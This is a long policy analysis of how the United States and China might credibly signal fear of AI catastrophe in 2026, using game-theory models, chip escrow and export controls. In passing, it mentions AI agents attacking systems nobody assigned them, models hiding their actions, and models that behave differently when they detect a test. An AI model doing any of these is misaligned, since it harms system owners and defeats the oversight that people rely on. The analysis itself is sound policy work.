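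By that evening, according to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had publicly agreed with Amodei. Microsoft's chief executive joined them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down, but that doesn't make Huang wrong.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He instead proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backed three bills to tighten chip controls, and counts OpenAI among those that still want to pace development.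 In December Amodei said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

President Trump opposed the idea from the start. Leavy (2026) applauded the "storm" of social media posts in which Trump argued against it that week, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejected it. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world had mixed reactions.

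On 29 September six companies joined the White House safety accord. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The terms did not include slowing down, so Nvidia could join without changing its view on whether to do so. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

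Trump's position on China has been less consistent. During Xi's state visit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he announced the "joint guardrails" with Xi, which, like the hotline, do not involve slowing American development.

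### An offer from a company

The companies' offers, like Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, are evidence of what the companies believe, not what the government believes. The government heard the same warnings and declined to act on them.

The offers are ambiguous evidence even about the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A leader has more to gain than its competitors from a deal that freezes everyone's position. Musk's agreement is harder to explain this way, since xAI was behind. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

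A company that really did slow down alone would also reduce its own lead more than the country's. Customers, investors and researchers could move to its American competitors, as some of the Pentagon's work moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. If Washington required all the companies to slow down together, the national lead would shrink, and the government would be sending the signal itself.

Foreign officials may not distinguish clearly between a government and its country's AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing sees the companies as part of the state, it may wonder why one part is asking to slow down while another refuses.

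### Two games with different endings

Whether a rival exploits restraint depends on what it wants most. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed. The payoffs in this table are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each pair. In this example, neither government fears a catastrophe, and each would save a little money if both slowed.

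| Neither side is afraid | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 5, 5 | −15, 15 |
| **United States races** | 15, −15 | 0, 0 |

If the United States slows, China gets a payoff of 15 by racing and 5 by slowing. If the United States races, China gets 0 by racing and −15 by slowing. China therefore races in both cases, and so does the United States.

Now suppose that both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the loss at 1000, as the fearful state did in the worked example. Most of the safety then comes from slowing together, because a catastrophe caused by either country would strike both. Slowing together removes 35% of the risk, which is worth 35 to each side, while one side slowing alone removes only 5%, which is worth 5 to each.

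| Both sides are afraid | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 40, 40 | −10, 20 |
| **United States races** | 20, −10 | 0, 0 |

This is an *assurance game*. China now prefers slowing to racing if it expects the United States to slow, because 40 is more than 20. But it still prefers racing if it expects the United States to race. Both countries could end up racing even though each would rather slow, simply because neither trusts the other. If China puts the chance that the United States will slow at q, it should slow when

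40q − 10(1 − q) ≥ 20q,

which means that q must be at least one third. A Chinese government that thought there was a 0.3 chance that Washington was fearful, and that only a fearful Washington would slow, would race. If a weak signal raised its estimate to 0.39, as in an earlier example, it would slow. In an assurance game, modest evidence can therefore be enough.

Proof of American fear would not be enough to make China slow if China had no fear of its own. In the first table, China races even when it is certain that the United States will slow. Mild worry is not enough either, because with these numbers the game changes only if each government puts the chance of catastrophe above about 3.3%. Proof of American fear is therefore useful mainly if China is already afraid, unless it also persuades Beijing that the danger is real.

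A bigger sacrifice can also turn an assurance game into one where the other side does better by racing alone than by slowing together. China's competitive gain from racing alone is 15 in both tables. If a long American halt let China take the lead for good, that gain might rise to 50. China would then get 55 from racing alone and 40 from slowing together, so even a Chinese government that feared AI catastrophe might race.

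### Kydd's middle range

Kydd's work on reassurance shows how two countries in this position might start to trust each other. In the model, each country is either trustworthy, with preferences like those in the second table, or untrustworthy, with preferences like those in the first. Neither knows which type the other is. They play the game twice, so each can learn from what the other did in the first round.

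Kydd finds that a first step can build trust if it requires a moderate sacrifice. An untrustworthy state will also make a very small sacrifice, so that it can exploit its rival in the next round. Even a trustworthy state will be afraid to make a very large one, because its rival might exploit it at once.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the United States first carries out a fraction a of a slowdown alone, while China watches and keeps racing. Both then decide whether to carry out the rest, and the payoffs at each step are proportional to the fraction it covers. If China is certain to be fearful, an ambitious United States loses 15a on the first step and gains 15(1 − a) by racing when China slows, so it will imitate a fearful one if a is less than one half. A fearful United States loses 10a on the first step and gains 40(1 − a) when both slow, so it will take the first step if a is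 less than four fifths.

| Chance that China is fearful | Share an ambitious United States would refuse | Share a fearful United States would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 50% | Below 80% |
| 50% | Above 33% | Below 60% |

In the second row, a smaller first step is enough to prove American sincerity because an ambitious government is less sure that China will give it anything to exploit. This uncertainty about China also makes a fearful American government more cautious.

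The main objection to Kydd's approach is that an AI race may not divide into rounds. If one side built a rapidly self-improving AI in the first round, there might not be a second round. The approach is safer while both sides believe such a system is still some way off, which is harder to believe than it was before the summer of 2026.

### A prize worth waiting for

Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about costly signals, because they study a country that is about to win. In their model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The leader sends a signal of size m. Its rival sees the signal and then either starts a preventive war, in which each side loses c, or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, and exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one.

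If the signal is a sunk cost, the leader pays m whatever it does later. Suppose that only a signal will prevent war. A restrained leader will pay it if

m < c,

because avoiding war is all it gains. An aggressive leader will pay it if

m < c + V,

because it also gets the prize. If war costs 10 and the prize is worth 100, the restrained leader will pay up to 10 and the aggressive one up to 110. Any sunk cost that an honest leader is willing to pay, a dishonest one will pay too, and then wait. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest find one modest use for such spending: voters might be angrier about a broken promise if the government had also spent heavily on making it believable.

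Penalties that depend on later behaviour work better. A penalty larger than V makes even an aggressive leader hold back, but the signal still doesn't reveal which kind of leader sent it, because an aggressive one would rather copy it than be attacked. However, Patell and Guest find that a large enough penalty can distinguish the two kinds of leader when an aggressive one is so worried about losing its advantage that it prefers war now to holding back later.

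Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising than public commitments, because they don't depend on voters or foreign governments caring when a promise is broken. They also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to exploit its advantage. For example, a country might build AI systems that cannot or will not design new superweapons, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

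Such guarantees would remove the incentive problem, because the government would be unable to break them, however much it stood to gain. But they create hard technical problems. Developers can't yet make models reliably refuse dangerous requests. The rival would have to check that the known systems had the promised limits and that no secret systems existed. An AI with these limits might still help build a successor without them.

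### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most practical idea is to hold chips in escrow with a third party. The United States would permanently place many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The placement would be permanent because, with a deposit of money due back on a set date, a government that expected a large gain could wait for the money and then break its word.

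Powerful AI might make a country so rich that even the largest deposit it could make today would later seem trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive state might also take its chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so that the aggressor would have to strike two targets at once.

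In the worked example, an ambitious state would save 20 by breaking a pledge to give up a fifth of its lead, so the deposit guaranteeing the slowdown would have to be worth more than 20. On the conservative assumption that the whole American lead is worth $740 billion, this gives a rough minimum of $148 billion in chips. Most of these chips would belong to private companies, which would want compensation for the risk.

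A slowdown would also need different rules for the chips. Patell and Guest would let the owner train models on its chips abroad, since the promise they propose does not forbid training. In a slowdown, the host would have to monitor what the chips were used for, as well as guard the building, to make sure that nobody trained a forbidden model.

### From sparing a rival to fearing AI

In Patell and Guest's model, a country promises not to exploit its lead. A country that made this promise might not fear AI, so some of their conclusions change when the aim is to prove that it does.

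Sunk costs can work better for proving fear of AI catastrophe than they do in their model, where an honest leader gains only peace from being believed and a dishonest one also gains the prize. A government that fears catastrophe gains safety when its rival slows, which an ambitious one doesn't, so a cost of 20 could separate the two in the worked example. But the separation failed when an ambitious state stood to gain far more from its rival's slowing, as it would if a decisive lead were within reach. Such signals should therefore become less convincing as a decisive lead seems closer, which is a reason to send them early.

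Slowing down also differs from spending money. A government that spends $100 billion on safety keeps its lead and can wait for the prize, but letting a seven-month lead shrink to four months reduces its chance of winning. Slowing is thus partly a foreclosure guarantee, and it addresses the rival's fear of being dominated as well as its doubts about the government's sincerity. Patell and Guest deliberately leave out the option of not building such powerful AI.

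Escrow is useful here only for guaranteeing behaviour. It does not prove that a government fears catastrophe, because an ambitious government might also keep its pledge to avoid losing its chips. Secret systems remain just as much of a problem, since a rival that cannot rule out a hidden training run has little reason to believe in a slowdown, whether it doubts the other government's fear or its intentions.

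### How much lead is there to spend?

A state can limit exploitation by slowing down by much less than its lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In the worked example, an ambitious state would give up at most 15% of its lead, and a fearful one at most 40%. Applying those limits to the three estimates gives the following delays.

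| American lead | Delay an ambitious government would refuse | Delay a fearful government would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | More than about 2½ weeks | Up to 7 weeks |
| 7 months | More than about 4½ weeks | Up to 12 weeks |
| 14 months | More than about 9 weeks | Up to 24 weeks |

The percentages are invented, but on any plausible numbers the United States could accept only a delay far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. A country could delay for two months to prove its fear without losing the lead, but to delay for two years on its own, it would have to make the lead much longer first or accept losing it.

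Most safety rules would delay AI development by far less than two months. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands might set the United States back 1% or 2% in the race, where it has a tenfold advantage in computing power. That is a good answer to the claim that any regulation would hand victory to China. It also means that adopting such rules is weak evidence that a government fears catastrophe, since an ambitious government would happily give up 2% of its lead to slow a rival.

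A slowdown might shrink America's lead over China by less than the time America loses, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Suppose the United States works at half speed for six months and so falls three months behind its old schedule. If China loses a month because it has less to copy, the lead shrinks by only two months. Stopping distillation, as Amodei wants, would slow China's progress but also make it less dependent on American progress, so a later American slowdown would hold China back less.

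The opposite danger is that a month of delay may put a country at a greater disadvantage as AI speeds up AI research. A seven-month lead could be comfortable while models improve steadily but decisive once they start to build their successors. A government that planned to give up two months of its lead might then lose first place.

### A halt with an expiry date

An expiry date limits how much of its lead a government can lose by halting development. A two-month halt would cut a seven-month lead to five months at worst, a loss of 29%. That loss is more than the ambitious state in the example would accept, but less than the fearful one would. A leader could also let the halt expire without announcing a humiliating reversal.

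But China could wait out the pause without slowing down. If Beijing knows that American companies will start training again in March, then by slowing down too it would gain two months of extra safety but give up its best chance to catch up. A fixed end date may also persuade Beijing that Washington is not very worried, because if Washington expected a catastrophe when the pause began in January, it would presumably still expect one in March.

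A halt that the government could renew would avoid some of these problems. Each renewal would be a new sacrifice and new evidence, as Gorbachev's extensions of the Soviet test halt were. If Chinese companies slowed down during the first two months, when they had a clear chance to gain ground, Washington would also have good evidence that Beijing was afraid too.

### A halt that continues only if China matches it

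The United States could instead offer to slow down whenever China does. This protects it almost completely from exploitation, but that also makes the offer nearly worthless as proof. An ambitious American government would gladly make it, because if China accepted, both countries would slow while the United States was ahead.

A better plan would begin with a short halt that didn't depend on China and extend it only if China followed. The United States would then lose, at most, the length of the first halt plus the time it took to notice that China was still racing. If the first halt lasted two months and detection took two more, the United States would lose four months of a seven-month lead. If detection took five months, it would lose the whole lead. Better monitoring would therefore let a fearful government begin with a longer halt.

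*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the electrical capacity of new data centres. It argues that AI needs huge additions of capacity to improve itself, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay. Outsiders could check such a limit fairly easily, but companies could still train new models in existing data centres and improve models without more chips. The limit would also preserve any advantage in computing power the United States already had.

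### Pacing and the threat of throttling

That last feature might be enough for China to refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual slowdown. Restricting the chip trade is the obvious way to throttle China's AI industry.

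The two tables show why a threat could get China to slow even if proof of American fear could not. If China does not fear catastrophe, its payoff is 15 if it races while the United States slows, and 5 if both slow. If throttling would lower China's payoff from racing by more than 10, and would happen only if China raced, slowing becomes its better choice. China would not have to believe that the United States feared catastrophe.

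The tables treat the two countries as equals, though, and permanent second place would make slowing less attractive to China. Suppose China counted second place as a loss of 10. A fearful China would still slow, since it would get 30 by slowing and could get only 20 by racing. A China with no fear would get −5 by slowing, so the loss threatened for racing would have to exceed 20 instead of 10. If China counted second place as a loss of more than 20, even a fearful China would need a threat or a better offer to slow.

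A threat also has to depend on what China does. The United States already restricts chip exports, and Amodei wants to keep those controls even while Washington seeks China's cooperation. Supporters of the controls reasonably argue that China will be more willing to agree to a slowdown if it expects to lose the race. But if Washington keeps the controls whatever Beijing decides, it cannot offer to lift them in exchange for a slowdown, and it can threaten only new restrictions. China could respond to those by restricting its own exports, including the rare earths that manufacturers need.

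A threat to tighten chip controls on China doesn't prove that the United States fears AI catastrophe, because a government seeking dominance would also want to slow China. The threat would look less self-serving if the United States also made a real sacrifice. Washington could order American companies to pause their largest training runs for two months, promise to ease chip controls if China did the same, and threaten to tighten them if it didn't. The United States would lose part of its lead by pausing, and the threat would reduce what China could gain by continuing to race.

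## Why Beijing suspects American AI safety warnings

Since 2022, Americans have warned that AI could become dangerous while their government has stopped China from buying the best chips to build it. Many Chinese officials and commentators think the warnings and the chip controls are both meant to keep China behind. They see the United States as an ambitious state that exaggerates the danger, or defines it to suit itself, so that other countries will accept American rules while American companies carry on as before.

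### Chip controls came before the warnings

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its stated reasons were weapons development, military decision-making and human rights abuses. The historian Chris Miller thinks "the real cause" was the National Security Council's judgement that such chips would drive AI progress, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. Three weeks before the controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

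None of these reasons involved AI escaping human control. OpenAI released ChatGPT about eight weeks after the controls. The best-known American warning, a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, followed in May 2023. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington had decided to hold China back and later found a safety argument for doing so.

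New American trade restrictions have also tended to come close to diplomatic steps on AI safety.

| American restriction | Step on AI safety | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: tighter controls on AI chips | 1 November 2023: both countries sign the Bletchley summit's declaration | 15 days |
| 14 May 2024: higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including chips | 14 May 2024: first official talks between the two countries on AI, in Geneva | Same day |
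| 2 December 2024: controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that people should control nuclear weapons | 16 days |
| 16 November 2026: tighter controls, including on chips in overseas data centres | 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | 3 days |

Some of this timing is probably coincidence, because Washington also tightened controls when no safety talks were near. But the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions at the Geneva talks, so Beijing was already connecting the restrictions with AI safety.

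According to a scholar at Fudan University, American officials promised to tightly control only a few technologies, a "small yard" with a high fence, but kept expanding the controls to cover chips, equipment, software and memory. The scholar thinks that in Trump's second term Washington has moved from denying China key technologies to competing for control of the whole global AI industry. On this account, the competition did not ease when Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, because his 2025 action plan called for exporting complete American AI systems to allies.

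Chip controls do cost American companies money. When Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, 4,500 times the largest penalty for a single violation of California's SB 53. This may be the largest cost the American government has knowingly imposed on an American AI company. But the restriction showed how much Washington wanted to stay ahead of China, and a government with no fear of AI would have had the same reason to impose it.

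Washington hasn't been consistent about containment either. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for a 25% cut for the government. A government determined to contain China, or terrified of Chinese AI, would hardly have done that.

### The conditions of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had become the main target of Chinese suspicion. It had published its paper on American leadership in AI on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. In Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a Chinese commentator objected that a technology company should not advise Washington on how to contain China. According to ChinaTalk, when Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying its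 models, many Chinese outlets called it a thief crying thief because it had trained those models on data taken from the internet without permission.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in early August that Chinese officials also privately feared Mythos, a closed American model that they could not examine. If a company warns that its own model is dangerous and then gives it to American agencies but not to Chinese ones, Beijing can believe the warning and still see the model as a weapon.

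On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack called "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Yuyuan Tantian (2026) begins with Amodei's prediction that AI could cure most diseases and end poverty. It presents Anthropic's technical success and plans for a record share sale as signs that this vision may be coming true, then contrasts them with public anger at the company in the United States. It also cites an accusation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sent users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. The account asks how a company convinced that it was saving humanity came to stand for surveillance and hegemony.

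The post then turns to the talks on AI that the two governments were planning before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it set two terms:

- Before any "substantive" discussions, the United States must prove that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.
- All the participants must jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

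These terms rest on the argument that Washington has "repeatedly retreated" from policing its own companies while trying to make its preferred safety limits binding worldwide. China would then be accepting rules that American companies had helped to write. The post objects to this double standard but does not deny that AI is dangerous.

That was a fair description of federal law in August 2026, although the companies did face some scrutiny through the June order against Anthropic and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. The order may also have strengthened Beijing's suspicion, because the government had responded to a safety flaw with an export control on foreigners.

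### September's reactions to the slowdown debate

Two weeks later Amodei published an essay calling for both a slowdown and measures to widen the American lead. The essay mentions China 12 times, according to the Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology analyst, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

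*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about the slowdown on 14 September and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Guo called for all sides to develop AI openly and for good purposes, and did not say that the danger was imaginary.

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But according to the Global Times, which carried the remarks, the ministry made them days before the essay came out, in response to American accusations of distillation. If that is right, the ministry was defending Chinese companies against a specific charge and had not commented on slowing down.

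By 16 September American officials had rejected the slowdown. The experts in Qi's article reconciled this with the theory that the slowdown was a government plot by arguing that the companies asking for it and the officials refusing it both wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

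### Whose views count in Beijing

These voices do not carry equal authority, and foreign reports often treat a newspaper column as if it were government policy.

| Voice | Standing | Position on American warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, in the official account of the November meeting | The country's leader | Both countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control |
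| Foreign and commerce ministry spokespeople | Official government positions | Fearmongering harms governance, and the charge of distillation is a bid for hegemony |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which officials often use to signal their thinking | Washington must regulate its own companies first |
| Global Times | Nationalist newspaper belonging to the *People's Daily* group | Both the call to slow down and the refusal serve to contain China |
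| Scholars, analysts and engineers | Personal opinions, within limits set by the Party | Commercial motives, double standards, and a need for outside verification |

The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reran the *Global Times* report on Amodei. That gives the report slightly more weight, but the two papers often share articles.

Lower-ranking voices in China tend to question American motives more bluntly. Xi has not publicly called the warnings a trick. He may leave the accusations to others so that he can still negotiate, or he may take the danger more seriously than the columnists do. Which explanation is right matters to American officials, because a leader who privately believed the *Global Times* would have no reason to slow down in response to American restraint.

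### Fear and rivalry in the same government

The Chinese suspicion combines the claim that Americans want to stay ahead of China with the claim that they don't fear AI. Many Americans plainly do want to stay ahead, and Amodei and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have both said so. But this is weak evidence that they don't fear AI, because a government that feared AI would also want chip controls if it thought its own engineers were more careful than China's.

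Suppose a fearful American government would restrict chip sales to China with probability 0.9 and an ambitious one with probability 0.95. If Beijing initially saw a 0.3 chance that Washington was fearful, the controls would lower its estimate only to about 0.29. These probabilities are invented, but as long as both kinds of government are about equally likely to restrict sales, chip controls are almost no evidence of whether Washington is afraid. They are much stronger evidence of whether it would exploit a larger lead, which is a separate reason for Beijing to hesitate.

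People in Beijing find it hard to believe that Americans sincerely hold the views they state about AI. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) recalls telling a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance that Amodei thinks AI will be immensely powerful, prefers democracy, and therefore wants democracies to control it. The acquaintance was baffled that there was nothing more to it. Zhang thinks Chinese political analysts read the same American posts and papers as everyone else but look for the real motive in company accounts and opinion polls, and so often miss how strongly Americans believe what they say and how much they disagree with one another.

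Zhang says Chinese engineers used to be more trusting, but many are now angry. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that AI might leave a few companies in control of most resources, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the technology. Chinese media, including the state-owned Yicai, covered his post sympathetically. Liu's fear is about who will own advanced AI, so an American slowdown that kept Anthropic in front would not reassure him.

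The theory that Washington is running a campaign of false warnings has a more basic problem, since Washington keeps contradicting the warnings. A government that wanted to frighten China into slowing down would be unlikely to have its president call extinction from AI a "hoax". The *Global Times* experts can still say that everyone involved wants to contain China, but if calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as support for the theory, neither is evidence for it.

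Ma's prediction is better because events could prove it wrong, though so far they have not. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, but no leading American company, including Anthropic, has announced that it is slowing down alone.

### Accusations of influence operations

Some Americans have an almost identical theory about China. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a "psy-op", a covert campaign to manipulate opinion. The White House adviser David Sacks thought it telling that China has no comparable groups campaigning for a pause. Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

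Each theory assumes that only one country will heed the warnings. If American warnings slow companies in only the United States or only China, they help the other country. If both governments believed the warnings, neither would gain an advantage. Siegel cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who observes that each side knows its own debate is full of conflicting opinions but sees a grand conspiracy in the other's.

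During the Cold War, President Ronald Reagan similarly alleged in 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. The Soviet-backed World Peace Council did fund some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Soviet agents had "no significant influence on the nuclear freeze movement". Foreign funding of a campaign therefore does not show that its supporters are insincere or wrong.

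The American accusations should count against the Chinese theory, because an administration trying to spread fear of AI in China would not tell its own voters that the fear is a Chinese plot. The accusations also make it harder for the administration to change its mind. If Trump became convinced of the danger next year, Xi could answer Trump's warnings by quoting his earlier posts.

### Confidence in the off switch

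Beijing also has reasons to doubt the warnings besides suspicion that they are meant to contain China. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), officials could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. Many people in China also find talk of an AI apocalypse remote and Western. A government this confident in its own power could accept that Americans' fear is sincere but attribute it solely to the weakness of their state.

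That confidence is more justified for an accident inside China than for one elsewhere. Beijing cannot shut down a data centre in Texas or recall every copy of a Chinese model that people abroad have already downloaded. It would also have to notice the problem first, which could be difficult if the model hides what it is doing.

Other Chinese texts, including the *Qiushi* essay on human survival, express the same fear as the American warnings. But foreign readers can misread such texts because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* might want protection from runaway models, American hackers or forbidden speech. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, urges caution about the growing Western belief that China worries about the same AI risks. It says outsiders saw more agreement than there was in an AI safety pledge that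 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024.

### Dong Ting's case for proof

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, made the most constructive version of the Chinese argument two weeks before the Yuyuan Tantian post. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but objects that American institutions write the standards, American companies build the models, and outsiders can't tell who did the testing. Access to Mythos followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Terms such as "frontier threshold" have therefore become tools of industrial policy that make export controls seem legitimate.

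Dong applies the same standard to China. To Washington, a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot check "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Dong also rejects the usual advice to build trust before cooperating. In Cold War arms control, cooperation came first, and seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections meant that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

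For AI, Dong proposes several kinds of evidence:

1. Third parties would test models before release for dangerous abilities, including writing attack code and deceiving people, and others could repeat the tests.
2. After release, systems would keep records that reveal any tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did.
3. Cryptographic proofs would let an outsider confirm that something had happened without seeing the model's weights or data.

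Dong concedes that these tools are immature, that governments would still argue over where to set the limits, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Checks would have to be continuous and designed on the assumption that states will try to cheat. A record of what one data centre did also can't rule out the existence of a secret one.

The proposal is useful because nobody has to settle whether Washington is sincere. Even an ambitious American government could be observed if it submitted to these checks. But the checks would show only what American companies were doing, so Beijing would need other evidence that the danger justified slowing down.

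### What the governments agreed anyway

The two governments began talking about AI without resolving any of this. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during those trade talks, the Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held talks in Geneva, so this dialogue was the first only under the trade mechanism.

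At the summit that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government's own text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

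The next round of the dialogue was due in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later the round had not yet taken place, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the published accounts of their meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue. The dialogue has met at least once, in September, but it is unclear whether the November round took place.

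The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ on what the leaders agreed.

| Account | What it records |
|---|---|
| Trump, to NBC | "Minimum guardrails", without a definition |
| Bessent, to CNBC | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |
| Official Chinese account | Xi's call to coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as admitting that "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day, he said that he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Bessent's account of the agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), is the most specific, and would go further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts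 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Even on this occasion, Bessent raised both safety and rivalry in the same interview, saying that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Did American measures at home help?

There is little sign that American restraints on AI influenced Beijing. The commerce ministry credited the September talks to an understanding between the two leaders, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention American regulation. The White House safety accord came three days after the September summit ended, and California did not sue OpenAI until November. The state laws were already in place, but Trump had tried to override them.

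Testing is the most plausible exception. Bessent could offer to compare ways of testing models before release partly because American agencies had begun to test them. But the testing gave Beijing little reason to think that Washington was afraid.

Other causes explain the agreements more easily. The break-in at Hugging Face had shown both governments that AI agents could attack systems nobody had told them to attack. Chinese officials were worried about Mythos, and both sides wanted to preserve their trade truce. An incident channel also requires little of either government. Even two ambitious governments would want one, because either might mistake a runaway program for a deliberate attack. They could therefore agree to it without believing each other's warnings.

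### A test or a bargaining position?

Washington could meet most of Yuyuan Tantian's first condition with a federal law requiring independent safety audits of American frontier developers, with published results. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both provide for independent testing. Six companies promised on 3 December to hire auditors, which might count as a start, but Beijing could dismiss the promise because the accord behind it has no penalties.

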